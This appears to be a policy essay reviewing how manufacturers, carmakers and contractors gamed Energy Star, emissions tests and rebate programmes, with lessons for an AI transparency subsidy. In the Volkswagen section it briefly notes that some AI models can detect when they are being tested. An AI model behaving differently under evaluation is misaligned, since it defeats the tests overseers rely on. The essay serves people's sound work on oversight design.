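The line shifted the market toward more efficient refrigerators. Models that met the 2004 or 2008 line used 12 to 18 percent less electricity on average than models that never qualified. The cap is higher for refrigerators that are larger or have an ice maker, so a manufacturer could in principle get closer to the label by making a model larger or adding an ice maker. Labelled models were slightly larger, and 61 to 71 percent had an ice maker, compared with 40 percent of the others, but they still used less electricity in absolute terms.

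Few models went beyond the label's threshold unless the EPA had announced a stricter one. Houde traces this partly to buyers. He estimates that 10 to 20 percent of them, depending on income, rely on the label alone to judge energy use and would pay $164 to $430 for the label. These buyers can't tell a refrigerator 20 percent below the cap from one 35 percent below it. Others compare running costs, but many ignore energy use altogether. Demand therefore jumps at the threshold and rises much more slowly beyond it, while each further saving still costs money to engineer.

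A manufacturer may also hold back a better design so that the EPA doesn't learn how strict the Energy Star requirement could be. American Action Forum's *The Competitive Effects of Energy Star* makes this argument, and Houde mentions it as a possibility.

In one simulation, Houde charged companies a $50 fee for each labelled refrigerator, which made the label less attractive. Fewer models sat at the label's threshold. More dropped back to the legal cap, but more were also highly efficient. In the model, then, the label makes some refrigerators more efficient and others less so. The gains outweigh the losses, since the fee raised average electricity use by about 13 kWh a year per refrigerator sold. *The Incidence of Coarse Certification* (Houde, 2018), an earlier paper, was less favourable to the label. It found that the label can crowd out efficiency and tends not to raise overall welfare,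 although it can raise welfare when energy prices are low or the threshold is very strict.

Clothes washers were an exception. Labelled washers bunched at the line in 2005 and 2006 but tended to exceed it in later years. Houde suggests, plausibly but without testing it, that the line for washers is harder to hit exactly because it combines energy and water use.

The EPA tried a more direct remedy in May 2011, a pilot that singled out the most efficient products among those with the Energy Star label. By August the agency had recognized 78 models in five categories, according to GAO's *Energy Star* (2011). Many companies in the programme complained that this created two classes of Energy Star product.

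### Twenty invented products

Houde's data are numbers that manufacturers reported, and the programme rarely verified them before 2010. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, tested how easily a dishonest company could get the label. Its investigators set up four fake manufacturers with websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones, and sought the label for 20 products that did not exist. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) reports that the programme certified 15, rejected 2 and had not answered on the other 3 when the investigation ended.

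One of the 15 was an alarm clock that the application described as gas-powered and the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that probably nobody had read the description, because the energy figures were plausible and the automated system only flagged unusual numbers for human review. A room air cleaner got the label although the picture on the company's website showed a space heater with a feather duster stuck to it. The programme approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. When the investigators claimed that their dehumidifier was 20 percent more efficient than any similar product on the EPA's list, someone from the programme emailed to ask whether the figure was correct, and accepted their answer that it was.

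Outside checks worked when officials insisted on hearing from the outside body instead of taking the applicant's word. Only 4 of the 20 products needed such confirmation, and the only two rejections were among them. Officials rejected a ventilating fan after the designated testing institute told them it had never tested the product, and a light bulb because it had no certification from an accredited laboratory. An air cleaner needed a file number from a safety laboratory, but it got the label after the investigators left that field blank and confirmed by email that the product met the standard. The programme never responded to the application for the fourth product, a string of decorative lights.

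GAO's test shows that lying would have worked, but it doesn't show that manufacturers lied. GAO did not examine the checks on products already in shops. A few months earlier, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *ENERGY STAR Program Integrity Can Be Enhanced Through Expanded Product Testing* (2009) reported that almost all the labelled products in its test sample met the standard and that most exceeded it. Real manufacturers had reasons to be honest that GAO's fake ones lacked. Mandatory rules also required them to report energy use, and some competitors bought and tested their products.

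### Whether more checking helped

The agencies reacted within weeks, ending self-certification and automatic approval by April 10, 2010, according to Wendt's *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* (2010). Since January 2011, an independent body has had to certify each product's data before the manufacturer can use the label. The manufacturer's own laboratory may still run the test under supervision, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

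Certification bodies also test products already on sale. In many categories they must test at least 10 percent of models, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category*. The EPA can nominate up to half of these, and the certifiers pick the rest at random. This mix makes sense because nominations let the agency follow up on suspicions, while random selection means no manufacturer can count on avoiding a test.

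It is hard to tell whether compliance improved. In 2023 the certifiers tested 1,218 models and 94 percent complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024). The EPA disqualified 74 models that year, 45 of them lighting products. The compliance rate in 2012 was about 93 percent, judging by ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013), which reports that one industry group's rate of 97.2 percent was four points above the average. The rate hardly changed in those eleven years, but there may have been little room for improvement, since nearly everything in the inspector general's sample passed before the reform. The reform made it much harder to certify a fake product such as the gas-powered alarm clock, but the compliance rates don't show that ordinary manufacturers became more honest.

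The clearest reported improvement came from closer checks on companies with a bad record. Light bulbs failed more often than other products, and many brands bought theirs from the same few factories. From 2013, the EPA required brands whose compact fluorescent bulbs had failed to submit more bulbs from the same factory for testing and to document better quality control there. The disqualification rate then "decreased meaningfully", according to the EPA's *ENERGY STAR Products Integrity Archive Page*, although the agency was judging its own work.

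Some manufacturers told GAO in 2011 that the cost of this testing might lead them to participate less. A voluntary scheme can lose honest companies if the reward is small compared with the cost of proving a claim.

### Appliances that did better in the test than at home

An independent laboratory that follows the official test exactly won't detect a product that saves energy only during the test. The best-documented American case is LG's refrigerators. The Energy Department's test required the laboratory to turn off the ice maker. Consumer Reports found in 2008 that one LG model used about 547 kWh a year with the ice maker off and 1,110 kWh with it on, according to Inside Climate News' *Energy Star Steps Up*. The *performance gap*, the percentage difference between the official result and ordinary use, was therefore 103 percent.

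The rule about ice makers applied to every manufacturer, and LG did not write it. The dispute was over what else LG could leave out of its tests. The test also required the coldest setting in every compartment, including the ice bin, and LG's tests had not allowed for this, Architect reported. In November 2008 LG agreed to modify the refrigerators in customers' homes for free and to pay the customers for the extra electricity. The Department of Energy accepted at the time that LG had followed a common reading of the procedure. The agreement had let LG turn off two heaters during testing, but a year later the department complained of "significant underreporting" of energy use, according to Courthouse News. LG replied that its French-door models had a "unique design" and that the department should set test rules for the whole industry, according to Builder's *LG Electronics Spars With Feds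 Over Energy Star Label*. In January 2010 a federal judge refused to let LG keep the labels. The dispute began with a competitor's complaint and led to the surprise loss of labels that Houde used to estimate the premium.

A similar argument arose over televisions in 2016. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, tested four large sets in a laboratory and checked 21 models from six manufacturers in shops. On sets from Samsung, LG and Vizio, changing the main picture setting also switched off the energy-saving features, with little or no warning. This could raise energy use by 50 to 100 percent or more, according to NRDC's *Are Leading TV Manufacturers Exploiting Weaknesses in the Federal Energy-Use Test*. The official test did not change the setting. It also used a video clip with much shorter scenes than ordinary television, and most Samsung and LG sets dimmed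 the screen when scenes changed quickly. NRDC estimated the cost to owners at $1.2 billion over ten years.

LG took "great exception" to the claim that it had exploited a loophole, MESA reported. Samsung had already denied that its dimming feature was meant to cheat the test, and said that it also responded to fast action in real programmes, according to NRDC's *Does VW "Cheatergate" Testing Issue Apply to Some of Our Televisions, Too?* In 2016 Samsung added that most people never change the factory settings. Vizio didn't comment. Samsung has a point, since NRDC's own estimate assumes that two thirds of owners leave the settings alone, as *Your TV may use more energy than you think, group charges* (2016) notes. But that doesn't explain why changing the picture setting had to turn off the energy-saving features, which stayed on in the other three brands that NRDC checked.

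After the diesel car scandal, the European Union funded a project called ANTICSS to look for the same behaviour in household products. It tested 24 models, and six did suspiciously well in the official test, according to Oeko-Institut's *Closing all roads to circumvention of EU ecodesign and energy labelling legislation* (2021). The project classed only one of them, a dishwasher, as clear circumvention. Its manufacturer declared a capacity of 16 place settings, but the laboratory could fit them in only by removing a rack and rearranging other parts, following instructions that buyers never received. As delivered, the machine held 12, and it used 29 percent more energy per place setting than in the official test. The other five were borderline. One was a refrigerator that switched off its display if the door stayed closed for 24 hours, and the official test includes no door openings.

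The project's researchers looked where they already had suspicions, so six out of 24 is not an estimate for the whole market. They also tested three televisions and found no circumvention. The report identifies the models by letter and not by maker, so it can't show what the manufacturers intended.

The project's method may be more useful than its count. The researchers repeated the official test with one small change, such as a slightly different load or room temperature, and looked for a jump in energy use that the change couldn't explain. The energy use of a generally efficient product should barely change. The researchers hadn't established that the modified tests give repeatable results, and regulators couldn't yet use them to prove non-compliance. But the method is a cheap way to decide which products deserve a closer look, and it is hard for manufacturers to prepare for.

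### A pass mark for AI transparency

If a government gave a tax credit to every AI developer that scored at least 70 out of 100 on a transparency test, it should expect many scores just above 70. That might still be a large improvement if most developers had scored 40 before. The government could then raise the threshold, as the EPA did, but probably sooner, because the 15 percent threshold for refrigerators lasted more than four years and a leading AI developer releases several generations of models in that time. A year's notice would also be long for AI, though developers need some notice to do real work to meet the new threshold.

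The lesson from GAO's two rejections applies to AI almost unchanged. An agency that pays for a safety test should get the result directly from whoever ran it, since an email from the developer proves very little. Examiners can also make small changes like those in ANTICSS, rewording a test's questions to check whether the score holds up.

Competitors are less likely to help catch gaming by AI developers, because they can't buy a developer's incident records or training data the way LG's competitors could buy a refrigerator in a shop and measure it. However, there are few enough leading AI developers for an agency to examine every one each year, while the EPA could test only a fraction of the tens of thousands of labelled product models.

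The largest difference is that energy use has a physical unit and transparency does not. LG and the Energy Department argued about which heaters should be on during the test, but neither disputed what a kilowatt-hour is. Consumer Reports could show a gap of 103 percent because both its numbers were in the same unit. A transparency score of 70 depends on how somebody chose to weight the items, and two developers with that score might give outsiders very different amounts of real insight. This makes bunching at the threshold more worrying for transparency, because a developer could reach 70 through surface compliance and give the public almost nothing, whereas a refrigerator at the threshold still saves a known amount of electricity.

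Measuring in kilowatt-hours also gives Energy Star a fallback that a transparency scheme would lack. In 2025 the EPA reportedly planned to close the programme, and by September 2026 it was finalizing a transition plan with the Energy Department, according to Freedman (2026), in *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*. The legal caps are also in doubt. The Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Moves to Permanently End Green New Scam Appliance Mandates* (2026) announced a proposal to end efficiency mandates for home appliances. If the cap for refrigerators disappears, officials can replace "20 percent below the cap" with 480 kWh. But if a transparency subsidy pays for whatever exceeds the legal minimum and the legislature changes that minimum, officials have to decide again what counts as exceeding it.

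## How carmakers responded to emissions tests

European carmakers had more money at stake in an official test than refrigerator makers did, and the test left them more room to influence the result. A car's official fuel consumption and its official carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions are essentially the same measurement, because every litre of a given fuel produces the same amount of CO2. Until 2017, both came from a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. A professional driver drove the car through a fixed series of speeds and accelerations on a treadmill while instruments captured the exhaust. A separate test measured how much the air and the road slowed the car as it coasted.

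*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) draws on media and industry accounts to describe how much freedom this procedure gave carmakers. Carmakers paid the outside companies that ran the tests, and the rules didn't expressly forbid them from sending in specially prepared cars. They removed optional equipment to save weight, took off side mirrors and roof racks, taped over the seams in the bodywork and over-inflated the tyres so the car rolled further. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the speeds used in the test. American law was much more explicit about what a test car had to look like.

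### What happened when the rating began to matter

Before 2007, cars' CO2 ratings appeared in advertisements and on labels, but no European policy depended directly on them. The European Union then announced a limit on the average rating of the cars each company sold. It passed the final law in 2009 and phased in enforcement from 2012 to 2015. No carmaker met the limit when it was announced, and those that changed nothing would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. Between 2008 and 2010, France, Spain, Germany and the Netherlands also tied their car taxes to CO2 ratings.

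To find out what this did to the ratings, Reynaert and Sallee obtained the records of a Dutch fuel card company. Its customers, mostly people with company cars, swiped a card at the pump and entered their odometer reading. After removing unreliable entries, the researchers had 24 million purchases by 266,000 drivers over about twelve years. They calculated each car's actual fuel consumption from the litres bought and kilometres driven, then compared it with the official rating.

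The performance gap was between 12 and 20 percent for cars released from 1998 to 2006, then rose to almost 55 percent for cars released in 2014. It grew for all ten brands with the most data, and Renault, Toyota and Ford had the largest gaps. The spread between models hardly changed, so carmakers probably did not single out a few models when gaming the tests. This makes sense because the limit applied to a company's average, and a trick that worked for one test car would usually work for the next.

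Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65 percent of the measured improvement since the policy began was false. To take an invented example, suppose a car was rated at 6 litres per 100 kilometres but used 15 percent more, or 6.9 litres. Its successor is rated at 4 litres but uses 55 percent more, or 6.2 litres. The rating fell by 2 litres but actual fuel use fell by only 0.7, so 65 percent of the apparent improvement was false. They value the missing CO2 reductions across Europe at $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, using a cost of $40 per ton.

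### Other explanations for the gap

A gap alone doesn't prove gaming. Some of it existed before 2007, perhaps because the test matched Dutch driving poorly. The rise since then needs an explanation, and a few causes other than gaming could have produced a rise.

Driving conditions may have changed. TNO (2023), a Dutch research organisation, followed a fixed group of cars and found that their emissions fell around 2020, probably because the government had lowered speed limits. Worse traffic or faster driving could have raised emissions earlier. To account for this, Reynaert and Sallee compared cars of different vintages on the road in the same month, when they faced the same weather, congestion and fuel prices. The gap still rose by about 41 percentage points. Also allowing for the age of the car reduced the rise to 34 points, the largest reduction in any of their main checks.

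People might also drive less carefully when their car uses less fuel. If so, the gap should have been larger and grown faster among diesel cars, which are about 30 percent more efficient than petrol ones. Reynaert and Sallee found no such pattern.

The percentage gap could also grow as rated fuel consumption falls. The old test ran with the air conditioning off. If air conditioning and similar extras add one litre per 100 kilometres to any car, the gap is 17 percent for a car rated at 6 litres and 25 percent for one rated at 4. But the gap also grew in litres, so this can't be the main reason.

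Company car drivers often don't pay for their own fuel, which may make their gap unusually large. In *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, a report from the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026) used records, mainly for private cars, that German drivers had entered on a website. The gap was 4 percent for cars from 2001 and about 37 percent for cars from 2016. It was smaller than in the Netherlands but grew by a similar amount. Díaz and colleagues describe the growth as steady, so the change in 2007 may have been less abrupt than the Dutch figures suggest.

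The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group. The law applied to every carmaker at once and adjusted each company's target for the weight of its cars, so all of them had to improve by similar amounts. Reynaert and Sallee accept that their evidence is only suggestive, though they can't think of a plausible alternative explanation. They also cite a study that found gaming in Japan, where fuel standards come in steps and the researcher could compare cars on either side of a step.

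Gaming therefore probably explains most of the rise, if gaming includes legal technology that performs better in the test than on the road. For example, some systems switch the engine off when the car stops. This saves fuel in city traffic, but the old test involved a lot of standing still, so the rating overstated the saving for most drivers.

### Who gained and who lost

Drivers who trusted the ratings spent more on fuel than they expected. Reynaert and Sallee nevertheless find that car buyers were probably better off than if carmakers had complied honestly, because buyers would have paid for that compliance too.

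One study simulated the Dutch car market of 2007 under a rule that every company must cut its average emissions rating by 5 percent. An honest company can comply by raising the prices of its cars that use more fuel and lowering the prices of those that use less, until enough customers switch. This raised the median price by €1,860. A company that games its ratings by 5 percent doesn't need to shift its sales, and it passes on part of the saving through lower prices. Even if buyers believe the false ratings completely, they gain €232 per household from lower prices and lose €17 by choosing the wrong car, for a net gain of €215. Without the rule, gaming costs them €24, partly because carmakers charge more for cars that seem to use less fuel.

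The result holds only if honest compliance would hurt buyers. In one scenario, carmakers could save fuel with cheap technology that was worth more to drivers than it cost. Gaming meant that buyers didn't get this technology, which left them €375 per household worse off. In two scenarios with more expensive technology, gaming left buyers €73 and €126 better off.

These figures leave out harm to the climate. With gaming, average emissions in the main simulation were about 6 percent higher than under honest compliance, and people bought more cars. Much of the resulting climate harm falls on people in other countries and later generations. *Reducing Emissions in Transportation* (Reynaert, 2022) gives estimates that include some of these wider effects. The European limit cut emissions by 4.6 percent with gaming and would have cut them by 12.6 percent without it. The policy's total value to society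 would have been about three times as high without gaming. If buyers believed the false ratings, the total was negative, so Europe would have been better off with no limit.

An AI developer's customers might also not mind if the developer gamed a transparency subsidy, as long as some of the money reached them as lower prices. Taxpayers and anyone who relied on the developer's disclosures would lose, and most of them would be unable to tell that the measure had been gamed.

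Competition makes it harder for carmakers to stay honest. In the simulation, a company that games while its rivals stay honest increases its profit by 20 percent without a rule and by 38 percent with one. In Reynaert and Sallee's table, the rule thus almost doubles the gain, although they write that it roughly triples it, both in the paper and in a summary for the Cato Institute. Staying honest while everyone else games costs a company 10 percent of its profit without a rule and 16 percent with one. These figures exclude the cost of gaming and the risk of punishment. Reynaert and Sallee suspect that companies felt safe because their competitors were gaming too, and a regulator can hardly impose crippling penalties on a whole industry.

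### Volkswagen

Nobody had forbidden taping a seam, but Volkswagen committed fraud. The fraud involved a different pollutant, nitrogen oxides, which diesel engines emit and which damage the lungs. American limits on nitrogen oxides were strict.

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. According to the notice of violation the EPA later issued, the software used clues such as the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on a treadmill. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models can now also detect when they are being tested.

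The discovery was partly luck. The ICCT wanted to show European regulators that diesel cars could be clean, and expected to find good examples in America. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three cars with portable instruments on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and both emitted many times the legal limit in results published in May 2014. Both had passed in California's official laboratory, so they weren't simply broken.

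Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. In December 2014 it recalled about half a million cars for a software update, but California's regulator retested them and found little improvement. Regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted what the software did, and it soon acknowledged that about 11 million cars worldwide contained it.

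In the United States, Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion, most of it for buying back or repairing cars. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay another $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. European cases took much longer. A German court convicted four former managers of fraud in May 2025 and sent two of them to prison. In August 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a carmaker can't escape liability to buyers merely because an authority had approved the car.

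Reynaert attributes Europe's slower response to the fact that national authorities enforced the EU's rules and were reluctant to be strict with their own carmakers. He also says that European law had no road tests and no formal definition of a "defeat device", the legal term for software like Volkswagen's. He isn't quite right about the definition, since a 2007 regulation defined and banned such devices. But it made an exception for protecting the engine, which carmakers interpreted generously.

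Volkswagen's fraud is much better known than the loose rules of the fuel test, which carmakers could exploit without lying. But those rules affected nearly every new car in Europe, and exploiting them led to no comparable penalties. This suggests that a subsidy program for AI transparency could lose more money to developers who stay within loose rules than to the occasional one that invents a result.

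German carmakers also cooperated to clean their exhaust less than they could have. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a fluid called AdBlue into the exhaust, and a bigger tank allows more cleaning between refills. The European Commission found that the companies had agreed on tank sizes, and treated this as a cartel. Reynaert and his co-authors estimate that the agreement did between €1.5 billion and €7.4 billion of damage to the rest of society. The Commission's fines would have been €2.7 billion before discounts, which is less than the middle of that range. Reynaert and his co-authors argue that acting together lowers the penalty each company can expect. The "industry peers" standard in the RISE Act would give AI developers a similar reason to cooperate.

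### A new test and an inflated starting point

The EU introduced a new laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars a year later. It lasts longer than the old test, includes faster driving and gives carmakers less freedom in preparing the car. In the German drivers' records, the stricter test cut the gap by roughly two thirds, from about 37 percent for cars from 2016 to 11 or 12 percent for cars from 2021 to 2023.

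The changeover also gave carmakers a reason to overstate their cars' emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 limits as percentage cuts from the WLTP ratings around 2021, so a company with a high starting value would have an easier target later. In July 2018 the European Commission reported signs that carmakers were inflating their values. Some had tested cars with the battery low, so that the engine burned extra fuel to charge it, or with the stop-start system switched off. The declared ratings were on average 4.5 percent higher than the measured results, and up to 13 percent higher for some cars.

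When a target is set as a percentage cut from a baseline, overstating the baseline by a few percent makes the target much easier to meet. Suppose a company's cars emit 100 grams of CO2 per kilometre and it must cut its rating by 15 percent. Declaring 100 grams gives it a target of 85. If it declares 104.5 grams instead, the target rises to almost 89, and it needs to cut its real emissions by only about 11 percent. Lawmakers closed this loophole by calculating the baseline from measured values instead of declared ones.

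Inflated ratings also make the performance gap look smaller, which may have made the new test seem more accurate at first. Earlier ICCT studies found that the gap grew from about 8 percent in 2018 to 14 percent in 2022. That roughly fits the idea that carmakers first wanted high ratings and then wanted low ones again, but nobody has shown that this change caused the gap to grow.

The tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation has the same weakness, because to qualify, a developer must spend more on safety research than it did the year before. A developer that expects the credit to become law could postpone hiring until the first year that counts. It would then receive money for an increase that was going to happen anyway.

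### Road tests and fuel meters

Since 2017, new car models in Europe have also had to pass a test on public roads with portable instruments, similar to the test that exposed Volkswagen. It measures nitrogen oxides and the number of soot particles. At first, it allowed new models to emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. It sets no limit on CO2, so it does little to discourage fuel ratings that overstate a car's economy on the road.

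The EU chose to measure fuel use in every car on the road. Since 2021, new cars have needed a built-in meter that records the car's lifetime fuel use and distance travelled. Garages read the meter during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have also read it during periodic checks if the owner agrees. New models approved under the latest rules must send the data wirelessly. The latest data cover 9.9 million cars and vans first registered from 2021 to 2024, according to the European Environment Agency.

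Carmakers can't prepare for this measurement as they would for a test, because it covers all of the owner's use of the car. However, they also build the meters and have supplied most of the readings. ICCT's *Coming Back to Reality* (2022) points out that the monitoring is useful only if the meters are accurate. Carmakers must demonstrate the meters' accuracy before a model goes on sale and in later production checks. National authorities must also test cars already on the road to verify their official CO2 values, according to the European Commission.

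When the ICCT published its figure of 14 percent, the carmakers' association ACEA objected that the drivers' records were "not fully representative" and that only data from the official meters would be adequate, Euractiv reported in *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. The meter data then showed a larger gap. Díaz and colleagues calculate that the gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, was 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those registered in 2023. The website has fewer company cars, which probably explains part of the difference between the two sources. The increase from 2021 to 2023 is less certain because the 2023 figure covers only 13 percent of that year's cars.

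Regulators have learned from the meters how large the problem is, but compliance still depends on the laboratory rating. The average official rating of new cars fell by 28 percent between 2018 and 2023, while Díaz and colleagues estimate that actual emissions fell by 15 percent. Nearly all of the real reduction came from the growing share of electric cars. Among cars with an engine, ratings fell by 16 percent and actual emissions by 1 percent. The law requires the Commission to assess whether, from 2030, it could adjust each company's results for growth in the gap between official and actual emissions. The ICCT argues that the data would allow this in 2027.

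### Plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from a socket and an engine for when the battery runs out. The laboratory measures emissions in both modes and combines them into a rating using a "utility factor", the share of driving that regulators assume will be electric. If a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on petrol and almost nothing on its battery, a utility factor of 80 percent gives a rating of about 30 grams. If the owner drives only 40 percent of the distance on electricity, the car emits about 90 grams per kilometre.

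Owners charge plug-in hybrids much less than the official emissions calculation assumes. Actual emissions were 265 percent higher than the official value for cars registered in 2021, and 401 percent higher, or about five times the official value, for cars registered in 2023.

| Test and cars | Source of real-world data | Earlier gap | Later gap | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old test, mostly Dutch company cars | Fuel card records | 12–20% (1998–2006) | about 55% (2014) | Reynaert and Sallee |
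| Old test, mostly German private cars | Drivers' own records | 4% (2001) | about 37% (2016) | Díaz and colleagues |
| New test, EU cars with an engine, except plug-ins | Built-in meters | 18% (2021) | 19% (2023) | Díaz and colleagues |
| New test, EU plug-in hybrids | Built-in meters | 265% (2021) | 401% (2023) | Díaz and colleagues |

The gap has continued to grow. Plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emitted 138 grams per kilometre on average, against an official figure of 28, according to *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim*, an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment. For those registered in 2024, the official figure fell by about 15 percent to 24 grams, while actual emissions rose by 5 percent to 145.

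Carmakers didn't invent the utility factor on their own, and they don't decide how often people plug in. The case resembles that of LG's ice makers in that the official procedure created much of the gap. But the factor gives a company good reason to sell plug-in hybrids to people who may never charge them. The EU's limit for 2025 to 2029 is an average of about 94 grams, adjusted for each company. A car that counts as 24 grams lets the company sell a much dirtier one and still meet its limit. If the same car counted as 145 grams, the company would have to offset it with cleaner cars.

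The ICCT estimates that about 100 million tonnes of CO2 were counted as saved but weren't for plug-in hybrids registered between 2021 and 2025, according to electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026). The average gap between official and real-world emissions was 99 grams per kilometre. The ICCT assumes that a car travels 240,000 kilometres in its life, so the gap comes to almost 24 tonnes per car. With about 840,000 new plug-in hybrids a year, that is 20 million tonnes for each year's cars.

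Regulators had planned to fix this by lowering the utility factor in two steps. The first took effect in 2025. In March 2026 the car and supplier industries wrote to the Commission's president to ask for a halt (*Freezing of the PHEV Utility Factor under EURO 7 and EURO 6*, 2026). The second step was due on November 29, 2026. One day earlier the Commission proposed postponing it until 2030 for cars that can travel at least 80 kilometres on their battery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *EU set to delay plug-in hybrid emissions rating update until 2030* (2026).

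The Commission said the delay would give carmakers time to invest in better plug-in hybrids and encourage longer electric ranges. A longer range lets owners drive further without petrol, but only if they charge the car. By then the Commission had four years of meter readings that showed a widening gap, but companies had planned their cars around the generous number and had a lot to lose from an accurate one. AI developers whose models had qualified for a subsidy under a lenient transparency score would have the same reason to resist a stricter one. The Commission says it will update the utility factor regularly from 2030, using real driving data. Member states and the European Parliament can still object to the delay.

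## How rebates and research tax credits were claimed

Carmakers and refrigerator makers profited from test results, however lenient the test. Many subsidy programmes require only a form in which the claimant reports what it did or found, and a government or utility pays based on it. The proposed tax credit for AI safety research would work this way, because each developer would report its own spending.

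### Refrigerators that became older on paper

Southern California Edison, an electric utility, offers free energy upgrades to low-income households. From 2009 to 2012, a household could get a new refrigerator if its oldest working one dated from 1992 or earlier. Replacing these older models saved far more electricity than replacing newer ones, because federal efficiency standards tightened in 1993. An average refrigerator from before 1990 used 127 kWh a month, while a similar one built under the new standards used 65.

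A contractor visited each home, worked out the refrigerator's year of manufacture from its serial number and decided whether the household qualified. The contractor got a fee for the visit, plus $25 for installing light bulbs in homes that qualified for a major upgrade. Half of the 22 contractors also installed the new refrigerators, for $224 each.

In a 2018 working paper, *The Welfare Costs of Misaligned Incentives*, Blonz examined the reports from 180,105 of these visits. Contractors had recorded about 12,000 refrigerators from 1992 but only about 4,000 from 1993. When the programme moved the cutoff from 1992 to 1998 in October 2012, the bunching at 1992 disappeared that month and reappeared at 1998, with almost 6,000 refrigerators against 3,000 from 1999. This suggests that contractors were misreporting, rather than that households with older refrigerators were keener to sign up, because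 contractors knew about the change in advance and households could hardly have reacted so fast. A neighbouring utility in San Diego used the same 1992 cutoff but gave the people assessing refrigerators no reason to misreport, and its data show no bunching.

The new cutoff also let Blonz estimate how many households had qualified under the original rule. Once a 1995 refrigerator qualified, nobody needed to record it as a 1992 model, so the reports from 2013 gave a fair count of the older refrigerators. After allowing for old refrigerators that households had since thrown out, Blonz estimated that 13.8 percent of households had qualified, while contractors had reported 27.3 percent. About half of the replacements therefore broke the rules. Honest mistakes can't explain the difference, since they should have been equally common in both periods.

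| Visits | Reported as eligible | Estimated misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.3% | 13.5% |
| Contractor also installed refrigerators | 32.9% | 19.0% |
| Contractor only assessed homes | 21.8% | 7.8% |
| Model number recorded | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Model number left blank | 60.9% | 47.1% |

Contractors who also installed refrigerators gained an average of $123 per household by misreporting, and those who only assessed homes gained $25. The first group misreported about two and a half times as often as the second. Edison didn't assign the two types of contract at random, so the firms that did installations may already have been less honest. However, Blonz sorted the contractors by their other business and found the same difference within each category. Separating the assessment from the installation more than halved the misreporting, but contractors who stood to gain only $25 still misreported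 a good deal.

Edison also told contractors to record each refrigerator's model number, so its age could be checked. Contractors left the number out in a tenth of visits, and misreporting was far more common in those visits. The 47.1 percent is probably too high, because Blonz assumes that refrigerators with and without a recorded number were equally likely to be old. Labels on old refrigerators can be hard to read, and even after the cutoff moved, 18 percent of the reports on pre-1993 models had no number. Still, Edison never checked the ages against the numbers it had.

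The utility conducted its audits only after the contractor had taken the old refrigerator away. The auditors checked whether the household had received the new refrigerator on the bill, and it had. An auditor of an AI subsidy could make the same mistake by confirming that a research project took place without checking whether it qualified.

The published version of *The Costs of Misaligned Incentives* (Blonz 2023) estimates that each ineligible replacement reduced the programme's benefits by $106 and saved 30 percent less electricity than an eligible one. The working paper put the electricity shortfall at about half, so some of its other figures may have changed too. Without the misreporting, the programme would have gained $60 per replacement. If half of the replacements gained $60 and the other half lost $106, the average was a loss of $23. Misreporting by contractors therefore turned the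 programme's net gain into a net loss, even though every household got a working refrigerator.

Blonz suggests that Edison could have asked for a photograph of the serial number plate. That would have made lying harder but not impossible. Hill (2026) reports in *Fake photos, fraudulent claims* that an Australian state regulator suspended a company from an energy upgrade scheme in August 2026 for allegedly submitting doctored photos and false customer details.

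### Work that is hard to inspect

A claim can also be accurate and still describe poor work. In *Moral Hazard and the Energy Efficiency Gap*, Giraudet, Houde and Maher studied about 3,000 home energy upgrades subsidized by a utility in Gainesville, Florida. They separated work whose quality a homeowner can easily see from work that is hard to judge, such as insulation and duct sealing, and compared energy savings by the day of the week the crew did the job. Hard-to-judge work saved significantly less energy when crews did it on a Friday, and the savings could vanish.

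The usual explanations for disappointing savings don't fit this pattern. Engineers may overestimate the savings, or families may run the air conditioning more once it costs less, but neither depends on the day a crew installed the insulation. Tiredness at the end of the week probably plays a part, but tired workers should do all their work worse, unless they take more care over the parts a customer can check. The result also held up when Giraudet and colleagues tested whether contractors saved particular jobs for Fridays. The best explanation is that workers put in less effort where nobody would notice, like the contractor in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model who finishes on time but neglects the details.

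The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Giraudet and colleagues report that the gap between predicted and actual savings shrinks by 70 percent once they account for Fridays. If a fifth of the work took place on Fridays and saved nothing, that figure would imply a total shortfall of about a quarter of the predicted savings. But Giraudet's 2025 review of the field, *How to best design subsidies for home energy retrofits?*, puts the Florida shortfall in the same range as a 70 percent shortfall in Michigan. With a shortfall that large, accounting for Fridays could shrink the gap as much as reported only if the Friday jobs had increased energy use considerably.

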